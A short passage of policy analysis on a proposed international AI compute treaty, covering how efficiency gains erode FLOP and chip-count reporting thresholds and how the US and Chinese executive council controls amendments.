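Suppose researchers find a training method that lets a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP achieve what used to take 10<sup>23</sup>. The head of the technical body lowers the reporting threshold to 10<sup>21</sup> the same day, but China or the United States refuses to confirm the change. So from day 31, runs of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP again need no report, and sixteen unregistered H100s can finish one in about a week. Larger runs are less of a problem, because each country's inspectors can still refuse to approve individual runs.

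The definitions also have to change together. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. The treaty would then apply to ordinary workstations.

Other members have little say in these changes. They may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect for everyone once the MIRI treaty's executive council agrees. That council initially consists of the United States and China. A country that joined when the threshold was 16 chips could later be bound by a threshold of eight. It could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling every covered cluster on its territory.
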